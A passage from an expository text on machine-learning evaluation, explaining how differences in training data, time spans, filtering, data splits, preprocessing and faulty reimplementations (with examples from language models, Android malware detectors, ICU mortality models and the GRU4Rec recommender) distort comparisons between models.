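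Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch to compare designs, including 16 transformers that tested Canon layers. These came in pairs, with and without the layers, at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair trained on the same one or two trillion tokens in the same order, with the same seed, and Allen-Zhu trained every model at its two best learning rates from a wider search. At each size, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score on 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. The gain was 0.8 to 1.5 points when Allen-Zhu took each model's best score for each task, but the worst-against-best result doesn't depend on that choice. The 8-billion model with Canon layers also reached the plain model's final score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with about 30% fewer tokens. The Canon models also use a reduced form of the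 code that marks each token's position, so the gains reflect the combined effect of both changes.

Differences in data could easily have hidden this gain. Allen-Zhu cites figures from Nvidia in which 8-billion-parameter models trained on the dataset used here score 3 points higher than models trained on DCLM and 7 points higher than models trained on FineWeb-Edu, two other public datasets. These averages cover 10 benchmarks instead of 13, so the comparison is rough. But a Canon model trained on FineWeb-Edu would probably have scored several points lower than a plain transformer trained on Nvidia's data, despite having the better design.

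*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain how data and design can both matter. It plots the error of more than 6,000 saved versions of language models at predicting general text against their error on test questions. For a given training dataset, the points fell on a smooth curve. Changing the dataset shifted the whole curve, while changing the tokeniser or even the architecture barely moved it. Two models that learned from the same data and predict general text equally well should therefore do about equally well on the tests.

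Canon layers are consistent with this, since a better design can bring a model to a given error with fewer tokens and so move it further along the same curve, while better data gives it a different curve. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters. The researchers lacked the computing power to train every combination of data, tokeniser and architecture, so for each factor they compared models that matched on the other two.

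### The same seed with different starting weights

Allen-Zhu gave both models in a pair the same seed so that they would start the same. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, found that this doesn't always work. In their project, an AI research system designed and ran experiments on small language models. One experiment, in the form of the two-by-two table, crossed two designs, with and without certain position-dependent attention terms, with two treatments of the training text, which either repeated passages or restated them compactly. It tested for an interaction, meaning whether the benefit of restating depended on the design.

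The first estimate was −0.69. But the two designs drew their random starting weights in different orders, so 53 of the 140 blocks of weights they shared started with different values despite the identical seed. Copying the shared weights from one model to the other changed the estimate to +0.07, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The smaller design still scored lower overall.

Interactions are fragile in this way because they combine four scores. If each score varies independently by chance with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $1.4\sigma$, and the interaction has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$. In the invented table, a standard deviation of half a point per score would give the interaction a standard deviation of 1, which would make the observed interaction of 1 indistinguishable from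 chance. Identical starting weights cancel some of that variation, but someone needs to check that the weights are in fact identical.

### Comparing models that already exist

Most groups can't retrain dozens of models. An alternative is to compare pairs of released models that happen to differ in only one respect, as *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) did for models trained on DNA sequences. It tested 40 models on 100 tasks, such as finding where a cell cuts and joins genetic messages. The models stayed frozen, and a simple classifier learned each task from their outputs. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

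To isolate the effect of training data, both models in a pair had to have the same architecture and tokeniser, and one could be at most twice as large as the other. Only nine of the 780 possible pairs among forty models gave a controlled comparison of training data. In six of the nine, one model had learned from human DNA only and the other from many species. The many-species models led by only 0.018 on average. They led by 0.076 on tasks about which stretches of DNA are accessible in the cell, but trailed by 0.025 on tasks about viruses. In two other pairs, models trained on a general mix of species beat a model trained mainly on microbes by 0.084, and by 0.222 on the cutting and joining task. In the ninth pair, a model trained on selected genes from complex organisms beat one trained on a broad mix of species by 0.063.

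Matched pairs of released models are much better evidence than a leaderboard, but weaker evidence than retraining. Some models have no counterpart. The models trained on plant genomes, for example, also have architectures that no other model in the set shares, so Ledneva and colleagues decline to say whether these models' strengths come from the plant data or the design. The result for selected genes comes from a single pair, and may also reflect other choices that its developers made in training. The matching also uses broad categories, so two models can both count as "many species" even if they were trained on different genomes, for different lengths of time, and with different amounts of tuning.

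Researchers can also measure what pretraining added to a model by comparing it with an untrained copy. Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026), in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, did this for 23 configurations of models that analyse EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. For each configuration, they built a copy with the same architecture and random weights, froze the weights of both, and trained the same kind of small classifier on top of each for 34 datasets. They scored the classifiers by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the right answers beyond chance, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

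Pretraining raised kappa by 0.070 on average. It helped most with recognising sleep stages (0.162) and clinical diagnosis (0.105), and not at all with detecting the brain's response to a stimulus (−0.002). On one dataset of imagined movements, a model called REVE scored 0.18 higher than one called EEG-DINO. The gap was already there when both models had random weights, and pretraining added about 0.05 to each. Without the untrained copies, readers might conclude that REVE had learned from better recordings.

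The average gain then almost disappeared, from 0.070 to 0.002, when both classifiers also received measurements that EEG researchers have used for decades, such as the strength of the signal at each frequency. For these models, pretraining on thousands of hours of recordings had mostly produced information that a short calculation also provides. There were exceptions, including REVE, which kept a gain of 0.066 on responses to a stimulus. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues froze the models because fine-tuning mixes what a model learned in pretraining with what it learns from the task. When they fine-tuned one model and its untrained copy, both improved by similar amounts.

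### The cost of retraining

The main argument against matched comparisons is that they require too much compute. *FTFM* (Grabocka, 2026) makes this argument openly. Its model predicts missing labels in tables after learning from millions of other tables, many of them artificial. The paper acknowledges that benchmark scores alone can't show whether such a model performs well because of its architecture, but says that retraining the competitors on the same tables was "infeasible within our available computational budget".

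Retraining baselines can take a great deal of compute. Training Grabocka's model took about 2,400 GPU-hours, and TabFM, one of its competitors, has more than 13 times as many weights. The BERT study spent 9,800 GPU-hours on three models that were already old, as much as training ten BERTs from scratch. One of Allen-Zhu's runs with 8 billion parameters takes about 40,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly 100,000 dollars, so Allen-Zhu tried several learning rates instead of repeating runs with new seeds. TabFM also can't be retrained faithfully because its developers released code and weights without a technical report, which leaves the training recipe incomplete.

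A group can also learn something about its method without retraining every competitor, by training the new model on an older model's dataset, if that dataset is public. This fills the cell with 72 in the invented table instead of the one with 76, and it takes one run however many baselines used that dataset. Antoun and colleagues worked this way. So did Grabocka, in a first stage of training that used the same generator of artificial tables and the same number of training updates (500,000) as TabICLv2, a leading open model. On 4,000 new tables from that generator, Grabocka's model made better predictions than TabICLv2. This is useful evidence, but the models differ in size, with 122 million weights in Grabocka's and 28 million in TabICLv2. The test tables also came from the same source as the training tables, so the result shows that the design can fit such data but not how well it handles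 real tables.

Nityasya and colleagues propose a way to share the cost. Developers would go on training their best model on whatever data they like, and would also release a version trained on a standard public dataset. Suppose ten groups publish one model each, one after another. If every group retrained all earlier models on its own data, that would take 45 extra runs, and with a standard dataset it takes at most ten. They want the standard datasets in several sizes, because a method that wins with little data can lose with a lot, and they want new editions from time to time so that the text doesn't become outdated. (An evaluator also has to check whether a model's training data is newer than the test, a separate difficulty that comes up with time spans.)

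A matched comparison between smaller models takes less compute, but it can miss real differences. In Allen-Zhu's earlier work, Canon layers showed no clear benefit at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common scale for university research, because results varied too much between seeds. BERT's lead over GPT-1 was also much smaller after short training. A clear difference in a small experiment is therefore good evidence for that scale, but failing to find one is little evidence about larger models.

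Groups that lack the resources for any of this can reasonably leave the baselines on their old data if they claim only that their finished system is better. Grabocka's model ranked first of 29 methods on the BeyondArena benchmark, just ahead of TabPFN-3, but Grabocka's own figures suggest that the training data contributed to its performance. On another benchmark, the same architecture had an average error of 0.169 after the first stage of training and 0.161 after two more stages, which added real tables, larger tables and more updates.

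### Competitions that fix the data or the method

Some competitions remove the confound through their rules. *DataComp-LM* (2024) fixes the method and lets entrants change the data. It supplies 240 trillion tokens of web text, ready-made training recipes and 53 tests. Entrants decide how to deduplicate the text, filter it and mix its sources, for models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters. The differences between entries are therefore effects of the data, like the 6 in the top row of the invented table.

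*DataComp-VLM* (Farina et al., 2026), the newest competition in the series, applies the same rules to models that take both images and text. Entrants train models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 6 to 200 billion tokens and test them on up to 52 benchmarks. In the paper's own experiments, the mixture of data types mattered more than filtering out poor examples. With the best mixture, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 63.6% on 33 core tasks, 5.4 points more than with FineVision, previously the best open dataset. In the August 2026 revision, Farina et al. say they will release the dataset and the other materials.

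A fixed recipe keeps differences in method out of the comparison, but it identifies the best dataset only for that recipe. If data and method interact, as they did between GPT-1 and BERT, another recipe could favour a different dataset. Entrants would have to repeat the competition with a second recipe to find out.

BabyLM, a contest in training language models on about as much language as a person hears while growing up, limits the data and leaves the method open. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), the call for papers, describes two English tracks, with 10 million and 100 million words, and a new track that covers English, Dutch and Chinese. The rules also cap the total number of words a model may read, counting repetitions, at ten times the size of the English dataset. This limits the kind of imbalance found in the comparison of ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3, where one model went through the same data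 three times as often as the other.

Even so, the word limit restricts the amount of text more than its content. On 8 September 2026, the model by Yang and colleagues led the 10-million-word track with an overall score of 42.25, and the best entry from another group had 41.80. About a fifth of the text Yang and colleagues used consisted of passages paired with shorter or reworded versions written by a much larger language model. The rules allow entrants to rework the text within the word limit, so the 0.45-point difference reflects both the choice of text and the training method. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues continued training one earlier model with their new method and, separately, with ordinary training, using the same cumulative number of words. The new method scored higher with both seeds they tried.

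## Differences in time span, filtering and preprocessing

Two research groups can use the same data source and still train and test on different examples, because they may include different years, drop different records and transform the rest differently. Results tables seldom show these choices.

### Training windows and drift

A longer training span gives a model more examples, and a more recent one gives it examples closer to the test. Suppose an older model was trained on data from 2014 to 2016, a newer one was trained on data from 2014 to 2019, and a group tests both on data from 2020. The newer model had twice as many years of data, and its data end one year before the test instead of four. If the older model scores 70 and the newer one scores 80, the group could retrain the older method on data from 2017 to 2019, which is also three years but more recent. A score of 79 would mean that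 recency accounts for almost the whole gain.

Recency matters because of drift, a change over time in the examples or in how they relate to the right answers. Drift has been measured clearly in malware detection, where criminals keep rewriting their programs and the Android system changes too. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the malicious apps and raises few false alarms.

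| Training and test apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. Malware comes in families of close variants, and a random split is likely to put at least one variant of every family in the training data. A detector in use has to classify apps from families that did not exist when it was trained. When the malicious and harmless apps come from different periods, a detector can also learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they call.

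Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require that every training app predate every test app, and that malicious and harmless apps come from the same period. (They also require a realistic share of malware in the test set.) To summarise the decline in one number, they divide the test period into $N$ slots, such as months, and compute the Area Under Time,

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2},$$

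where $f_k$ is the F1 in slot $k$. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three months has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7, and so does one that scores 0.7 every month. The declining detector is the better choice for someone who retrains every month, and the steady one for someone who can't retrain.

The ranking of the real detectors also changed. Over the two test years, a neural network had an AUT of 0.64, Drebin 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32, but Drebin did better than the network for the first few months. MaMaDroid had the best published score, an F1 of up to 0.99, but on a test set that was 86% malware.

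A random split is still a legitimate test of how well a method learns when the data doesn't change over time, and Pendlebury and colleagues accept it for that purpose. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that only a split by time tests how a method will perform in deployment. The problem arises when authors compare a score from a random split with a score from a split by time.

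Later work found similar declines over longer periods. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from 2014 to 2025, leaving out 2015. LightGBM, using features extracted without running the apps, had an F1 of 91.6 (out of 100) on apps from 2014, 40.3 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 35.7 on apps from 2018 to 2025. F1 varied widely within the two later periods, with standard deviations of 32 and 24 points across years and training runs.

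Kamol and colleagues also tested a method that retrains every month on up to 400 newly labelled apps. It scored 95.9 on apps from 2014 and 70.5 on those from 2018 to 2025. If a paper compared this method with a baseline frozen in 2013, much of the gain would come from the new labels. According to the extended version of the earlier study, *TESSERACT* (2024), retraining doesn't make detectors fully stable.

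### Training data that reaches past the test date

Drift puts models with old training data at a disadvantage. Leakage helps a model by giving it information that nobody could have had at the time of the prediction. The risk of leakage is greatest with pretrained models, because their developers may have collected text or images long after the date of the test examples.

*Moirae* (2026) shows how the two effects can combine in one comparison. It presents a system of AI agents that examines Android apps without training on labelled examples. The baselines were trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, and the test apps date from 2017 to 2021. Over those five test years, the accuracy of one baseline, CL-Malware, fell from 92.5% to 61.5%, while the agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%.

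This is good evidence that the agents work better than a detector that has not been updated for five years. It is weaker evidence for the method, because the time spans don't match. The agents rely on a pretrained model, whose training data may include reports about the malware in the test if they run past 2021. A comparison could address both problems by testing only on apps newer than that model's training data and by retraining the baselines on all data up to the test date.

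Even the baseline's score is uncertain. *MARD* (2026), which presents another agent-based detector, reports 71.4% accuracy for CL-Malware on apps from 2021, ten percentage points higher than *Moirae* reports. The two papers may have sampled different apps.

### The choice of years

Even when data is split by time, which method does better can depend on the years used. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested five detectors on two datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, that follow all the rules in *TESSERACT*. On each dataset, it trained the detectors on one year, tested them on the next, and moved the window forward. The table shows the AUT of three detectors on Transcendent.

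| Training year | Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Average | | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

MalScan came last in three of the four windows and first in the other, which trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. A group that happened to use only that window could have presented MalScan as the state of the art without breaking any rule. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several windows. An average over four windows is still rough, but a model is much less likely to rank first on it by chance.

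The two datasets also gave different results for the same years. Drebin averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent, and the other detectors also did better on APIGraph. One possible reason is that the datasets dated apps differently. Transcendent used the date stored in an app's code, which attackers can change and newer Android tools remove by default. APIGraph used the date the app was first submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. The datasets also took apps from different sources and excluded different ones, and both choices act as filters.

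### How dropping cases changes a score

Filtering the test set can raise a score without any change to the model. Suppose the test contains 1,000 hard cases and 1,000 easy ones, and a filter, such as a minimum record length, removes half of the hard cases at random. Easy cases then make up two thirds of the test instead of half, so a model that does better on easy cases gets a higher average score.

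| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard cases | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy on easy cases | 90% | 82% |
| Accuracy on all 2,000 cases | 75% | 76% |
| Accuracy on 500 hard and 1,000 easy cases | 80% | 78% |

Model A gets 600 hard and 900 easy cases right before filtering, and 300 and 900 after it, so its accuracy rises from 1,500/2,000 to 1,200/1,500. In general, if $h$ is the share of hard cases, then

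$$\text{accuracy} = h \cdot a_{\text{hard}} + (1-h)\cdot a_{\text{easy}}.$$

The filter lowers $h$ from 1/2 to 1/3, which adds a sixth of the difference between $a_{\text{easy}}$ and $a_{\text{hard}}$. That is 5 points for model A and 2 points for model B, so A overtakes B. If A's authors test on the filtered cases and copy B's score of 76% from a paper that used all of them, they will report a gain of 4 points. On the filtered cases A leads by 2 points, and on the full set it trails by 1. (Filters can also change the balance between classes, which distorts some metrics in a further way.)

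Malware researchers often apply a filter of this kind when they label their data. They count an app as malicious if a minimum number of VirusTotal's antivirus programs flag it and as harmless if none do, and they leave out the apps in between, which tend to be ambiguous. According to Chow and colleagues, a threshold of four programs excludes over 56% of the apps in a large public collection that at least one program flags. They rebuilt the APIGraph dataset, which uses a threshold of 15, with lower thresholds and tested the detector HCC on it. HCC's AUT was 0.84 on the original dataset, 0.83 with a threshold of four and 0.77 with a threshold of two. The drop was larger over the last 18 months of the test period, from 0.84 to 0.68. Changing the threshold made no statistically clear difference for Transcendent, so a standard correction for it isn't justified.

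The choice of sources can have a larger effect. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from Google Play and measured an F1 of 0.78 on apps from the same store, but 0.27 on apps from other stores. When the harmless apps came from one source and the malicious apps from the other, F1 rose to 0.90, but it fell to 0.08 when they swapped the sources in the test set, because the detector had mostly learned to recognise the store.

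### Rebuilding patient groups from written rules

If authors described their filters precisely, others could apply the same ones. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tested this in *Reproducibility in critical care* for models that predict death in intensive care. They examined 28 published studies, all based on versions of MIMIC, a database from a Boston hospital. For each of the 38 experiments in these studies, they applied the stated selection rules to the database and counted the patients who met them.

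In half of the experiments, the size of the rebuilt patient group differed from the published one by 25% or more. The largest difference was 11,767 patients, between the 10,202 that one study reported and the 21,969 in the rebuilt group. That study had stated its rules, which were to include adults with more than six clinical notes and more than 100 words in them. Other papers did not state the minimum length of stay, or whether they counted patients again when they returned to intensive care. One of the closest matches, 10,696 patients against 10,066, came from a study whose rules also appear in full in a doctoral thesis.

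An unstated filtering rule can change the prediction task. In one study, 12.1% of patients died within a year of leaving hospital, but in the rebuilt group 24.6% did. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the study left out patients who died in hospital and didn't say so because it seemed too obvious to mention. Those deaths are probably easier to predict, since the same study reported a ROC AUC of 0.963 for deaths in hospital and 0.853 for deaths within a year. A model tested on a group that includes them would therefore score higher because its task is easier.

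Johnson and colleagues also trained two standard methods on each rebuilt group, using a simple set of measurements and no tuning. Logistic regression matched or beat the best published model in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did so in 82%. These figures suggest that many of the published models added little, but they can't prove it, because the rebuilt groups often contained different patients from the original studies. Some of those studies also predicted mortality only to check a model built for something else.

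Sharing code is the clearest remedy, but only 3 of the 28 papers had done so. Johnson and colleagues also ask authors to write "included patients with at least 1 heart rate observation" instead of "excluded patients missing data". *MIMIC-Extract* (2019) provides a shared program that extracts and preprocesses the records, so researchers don't each have to write their own.

### Split strategies in recommender systems

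In research on recommender systems, which predict what a user will buy or watch next, studies that filter the data differently often split it differently too. Many researchers hold back each user's last purchase for testing and train on the rest. One user's last purchase may date from March and another's from December, so a model predicting the March purchase has already been trained on what others bought in the following months. It can then recommend a product in March that only became popular later. A global temporal split avoids this by choosing one date for all users, training on data from before it and testing on data from after it.

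*Exploring Data Splitting Strategies for the Evaluation of Recommendation Models* (Meng, McCreadie and colleagues, 2020) found that 8 of 17 papers held back the last purchase or basket for testing, while only two split the data at a single date. It compared seven recommenders on two grocery datasets under three splitting strategies. The table shows results for three of the better models on the Tafeng dataset. The metric, NDCG@10, is higher when the right products are nearer the top of a list of ten.

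| Model | Last item held back | Last basket held back | One date for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple2Vec | 0.198 | 0.256 | 0.357 |
| NGCF | 0.185 | 0.273 | 0.379 |
| VBCAR | 0.174 | 0.255 | 0.374 |

Triple2Vec ranked first of the seven models when the last item was held out and third when the data were split at a single date. To check that such swaps were not due to a small sample, Meng and colleagues built 230 versions of three of the models with different hyperparameters and ranked them under each strategy. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.76, so about 12% to 24% of pairs changed order.

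However, Meng and colleagues also changed the filter. For the single-date split they removed users with little activity, using cut-offs of 30 items and ten baskets, and products bought fewer than 20 times. For the other strategies they removed only products bought fewer than ten times. On Tafeng the stricter filter left 1,997 users instead of 9,238 and 2,017 products instead of 7,857. The scores in the last column are probably higher partly because the models had about a quarter as many products to choose from. The experiment therefore shows that scores from the different setups are not comparable, but it does not show how much of the reordering comes from the dates.

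A new split can also bring back a shortcut that the official one had removed. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) studied a public set of children's chest X-rays used for pneumonia detection. Some groups keep the official test images, while others pool everything and split it again. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier only on properties of the image files, such as their size, dimensions and compression settings, and not on the X-rays themselves. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on sick and healthy children, was 99.2% within the official training images and 49.6% on the official test images, where guessing gives 50%. A model tested on a new random split could therefore do very well without learning to detect pneumonia.

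### Preprocessing that suits one model better than another

Groups that test on the same cases may still prepare the inputs differently. For example, a baseline might be trained on photographs 224 pixels wide and cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. It gets 196 squares from such a photograph but only 16 from a satellite image 64 pixels wide, unless researchers enlarge the image first. Normalisation, which rescales pixel values to the range used in training, can also go wrong. If a satellite file stores brightness from 0 to 10,000 and the code divides by 255, as it would for ordinary photographs, the baseline receives values of up to 39 instead of at most 1. Either mistake can lower the baseline's score.

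Giving every model identical inputs doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024) used ten datasets from competitions on the website Kaggle. They compared a standard data preparation, like that in most research papers, with the preparation a top competitor had developed for each dataset. They then submitted the predictions to Kaggle, which ranked them against those of the original entrants.

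CatBoost was the strongest model with the standard preprocessing. With the experts' preprocessing, the ranking changed considerably, the gaps between models shrank and CatBoost's lead disappeared. On one dataset, CatBoost finished at the top of the leaderboard, while XGBoost beat only 40% of entrants. When Tschalzev and colleagues replaced each category in the data with a number derived from the typical outcome for that category, XGBoost beat 99%. CatBoost computes similar numbers internally, so when every model received the same preprocessing, CatBoost had a step that its rivals lacked.

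Whether that is unfair depends on the claim. The standard preparation is a reasonable test for someone who wants a tool that works without manual effort, and Tschalzev and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, but it is a poor test of which learning algorithm is better once a specialist has prepared the data. Their own figures are also limited, because they ran each experiment only once and, where many entrants have nearly equal scores, a tiny improvement can raise a model's rank by many places.

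Preprocessing can also use the test data. In six of the ten competitions, the leading solutions computed some of their features from the test inputs, which Kaggle provides without the answers. On one dataset, the automated tool AutoGluon beat 53% of entrants with the experts' features and 99% when those features also used the test inputs. Using test inputs this way is legitimate if all the cases to be predicted are available at once, as with a yearly batch of applications. But a researcher who copies a score from such a leaderboard compares a new model with one whose features used the test inputs.

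### Steps that the paper leaves out

Authors sometimes leave a preprocessing step out of the paper, so whoever rebuilds the model has to invent one. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) rebuilt a model that finds flaws in digitised tissue slides, such as blurred areas, pen marks, folds and air bubbles. The original description was ambiguous about three details of training, so they trained a model for each plausible reading, as well as one without the original paper's main idea. The F1 scores of all these models lay between 0.673 and 0.688. The ambiguity therefore had little effect on the overall score, although the versions differed more on particular flaws.

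An undocumented step after training mattered far more. The model has to ignore the empty glass around the tissue, or it produces many false alarms there, but the original paper did not explain how it did this. Moutselos and Maglogiannis used a common rule that recognises tissue by colour and brightness. Blur makes tissue paler and brighter, so the rule classified much of the blurred tissue as glass. It excluded 41.4% of the area that experts had marked as blurred, but only 2.6% of the area marked as air bubbles.

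Blur that the model misses in an excluded area doesn't count against it. The model detected 89.2% of the blur in the remaining area, but the same predictions covered 52.7% of all the blur the experts had marked. Two groups could follow the published description exactly and report figures this far apart.

Moutselos and Maglogiannis recommend writing at least two defensible versions of each missing step, reporting the spread, and checking whether it is the same for every type of case. They did this for the training details but built only one version of the tissue rule, so they treat its measured effect as a lower bound. They also advise asking beforehand whether a step relies on a property that the thing being measured changes. Their tissue rule did, because blur changes colour and brightness, and a rule based on sharpness would have been worse.

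When comparing the rebuilt model with GrandQC, they applied the same tissue rule to both. GrandQC scored 0.755 and the rebuilt model 0.688, whereas in the original paper GrandQC scored 0.762 and the original model 0.784. With only 24 test slides, neither difference is statistically clear. The rebuilt model was trained on 2,185 clean image patches, compared with 63,000 for the original, because the original paper doesn't give the settings for extracting them. The new result is therefore a reason to doubt the published ranking, but it doesn't establish that GrandQC is better.

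### Matching the protocols

Researchers can remove most of these differences by using only the data that both protocols accept. Suppose hospital model A was trained on records from 2012 to 2018 and accepts patients with at least 24 hours of data, while model B was trained on records from 2015 to 2021 and requires 48 hours of data and a heart rate reading. A matched comparison would retrain and test both models on the same split of records from 2015 to 2018, limited to patients with at least 48 hours of data and a heart rate reading.

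1. List each model's training span, filters and preprocessing, and for a pretrained model the date at which its pretraining data end.
2. Retrain both models on the years they share, 2015 to 2018.
3. Test on later records, from 2019 onwards, and keep only the patients who pass every filter, which here means 48 hours of data and a heart rate reading.
4. Score both models on these same patients, with the same definition of a right answer.
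5. Report the results beside those under each original protocol, with the number of patients in each case.

Preprocessing needs more judgement. Any step that decides which cases or areas are included, such as the tissue rule, has to be identical for all models. Steps that convert inputs into a form a particular model can use, such as resizing or encoding categories, may differ, as long as each model gets the preparation that suits it.

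Reporting results under both protocols matters because they measure different things. In the example with hard and easy cases, model B performs better on the full test set and model A on the filtered one. A reader who will face the full range of cases should choose B, but could not tell this from the filtered result alone.

Matching also has drawbacks, and one is lost data. Kamol and colleagues wanted to compare three ways of describing an app and kept only apps for which all three descriptions worked. This made the comparison fair but cut the data from about 1.5 million apps to 858,859. Cases that pass every filter also tend to be complete and well documented, so all the scores may be too optimistic. To guard against this, researchers can also score each model on every case, using a default answer where the model's filter would have excluded the case.

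Retraining on a shared span changes the models. In the example, A and B each lose three of their seven years of data. If B was designed to benefit from a long history, a version trained on four years is no longer the proposed model, and its settings may not suit the smaller dataset.

When only the weights are available, a model can't be retrained on a shorter time span. Both models can still be tested on records from 2022 onwards, which neither has seen, but A's training data are then four years old and B's only one. Testing A on 2019 and B on 2022 would equalise the gap but compare the models on different years, and scores can vary between years even when the gap is the same. In the malware results above, Drebin scored 0.63 on 2017 and 0.80 on 2018, each time with training data from the year before. A sensible compromise is to report both models' scores for every available year after 2021.

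Competition organisers can avoid the problem by fixing the dates for all entrants in advance. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android malware detection competition that ranks entries by AUT, using one training set of 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and four test sets from 2020 to 2022. This requires a dated dataset covering several years. As *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points out, most security benchmarks lack usable dates, and no split of a single snapshot can show how a model's performance changes over time.

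## Rebuilding an earlier model from its paper

Retraining a baseline under a new protocol requires its training code. If that code was never released or no longer runs, researchers have to reimplement the model from its paper. Mistakes in the reimplementation usually lower the baseline's score, which increases the new model's apparent gain by the same amount.

### What a paper leaves open

GRU4Rec, a recommender from 2015, illustrates the gaps a paper can leave. It predicts which product a visitor to an online shop will click next from the earlier clicks in that visit, or session. It turns each clicked product into a list of numbers, its embedding, and feeds the embeddings one by one into a gated recurrent unit, a network that keeps a running summary of the session. It scores every product by multiplying its embedding with that summary and recommends the products with the highest scores.

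This part of the code is easy to write from the paper. The training procedure requires many more decisions, and a wrong decision rarely stops the program from running.

**The loss.** GRU4Rec can use cross-entropy, which first turns the scores $s_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

and then penalises the model by $-\ln p$ for the product the visitor really clicked. Some library functions apply the softmax themselves, so a programmer who also applies it by hand applies it twice. Suppose there are 100 candidate products and the model is certain of the right one, so the first softmax gives 1 for that product and 0 for the other 99. The second gives the right product $e/(e+99)$, or 2.7%. The loss is then 3.6 for a perfect answer, and the model gets little useful feedback.

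**Sampling.** Scoring every product at every step is slow, so GRU4Rec compares the right product with a sample of wrong ones. Some are the right products for other sessions processed at the same time. GRU4Rec draws the others with probability proportional to their popularity raised to a power $\alpha$. If one product has 100 times as many clicks as another, it is drawn 100 times as often with $\alpha = 1$ and 10 times as often with $\alpha = 0.5$.

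The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. GRU4Rec uses Adagrad with Nesterov momentum, but the built-in Adagrad in the two main libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow, lacks this momentum. Someone who reads "Adagrad" and calls the library function therefore gets a different optimiser.

**Data order.** GRU4Rec processes many sessions in parallel, one click at a time. When a session ends, another takes its slot, and the model resets that slot's hidden state to zero. Without the reset, the model would use clicks from one session to predict clicks in another.

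A stopping rule ends training either after a fixed number of steps or when the validation loss stops falling. This choice alone can make a baseline perform far worse than it should, as happened with BERT4Rec, a later recommender.

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of decision that programmers can't settle from a model's paper alone. They can recover some from the code of related papers and others only by running the program and watching its logs. For example, applying softmax twice would make the logged loss stop falling too early. The rest are habits shared across a field, such as standard preprocessing.

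### Six versions of GRU4Rec

Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, examined six versions of GRU4Rec that other programmers had published. Hidasi is one of the model's creators, so they knew what a faithful copy should contain, but they also had an interest in the original performing well. They published their experiment code for others to check.

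The version in Microsoft Recommenders, a popular collection, is a different algorithm. It uses product categories as an extra input and scores products with a separate network, which is so slow that the accompanying example ranks only 50 products. Hidasi and Czapp excluded this version from their measurements.

The other five have the right architecture but lack the option to use one embedding both for reading a product and for scoring it, which helps on some datasets. Four also contain bugs or settings that users can't change. GRU4REC-pytorch applied the softmax twice and reset the session summaries at the wrong times. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but GRU4Rec_Tensorflow treated the share to switch off as the share to keep, so a user who entered 0.1 would have switched off 90%. Only Torch-GRU4Rec was mostly correct, but a typo stopped it from running.

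To measure the damage, Hidasi and Czapp used five public datasets of shopping sessions and tested on the last day or week of each. They tuned the official version on each dataset with 200 trials and gave the other versions the same settings where they accepted them. The metric, recall@20, is the share of cases in which the next product was among the model's top 20. The table shows the results with the cross-entropy loss, after Hidasi and Czapp had fixed little more than the errors that stopped the code from running.

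| Version | Yoochoose | Rees46 | Coveo | RetailRocket | Diginetica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
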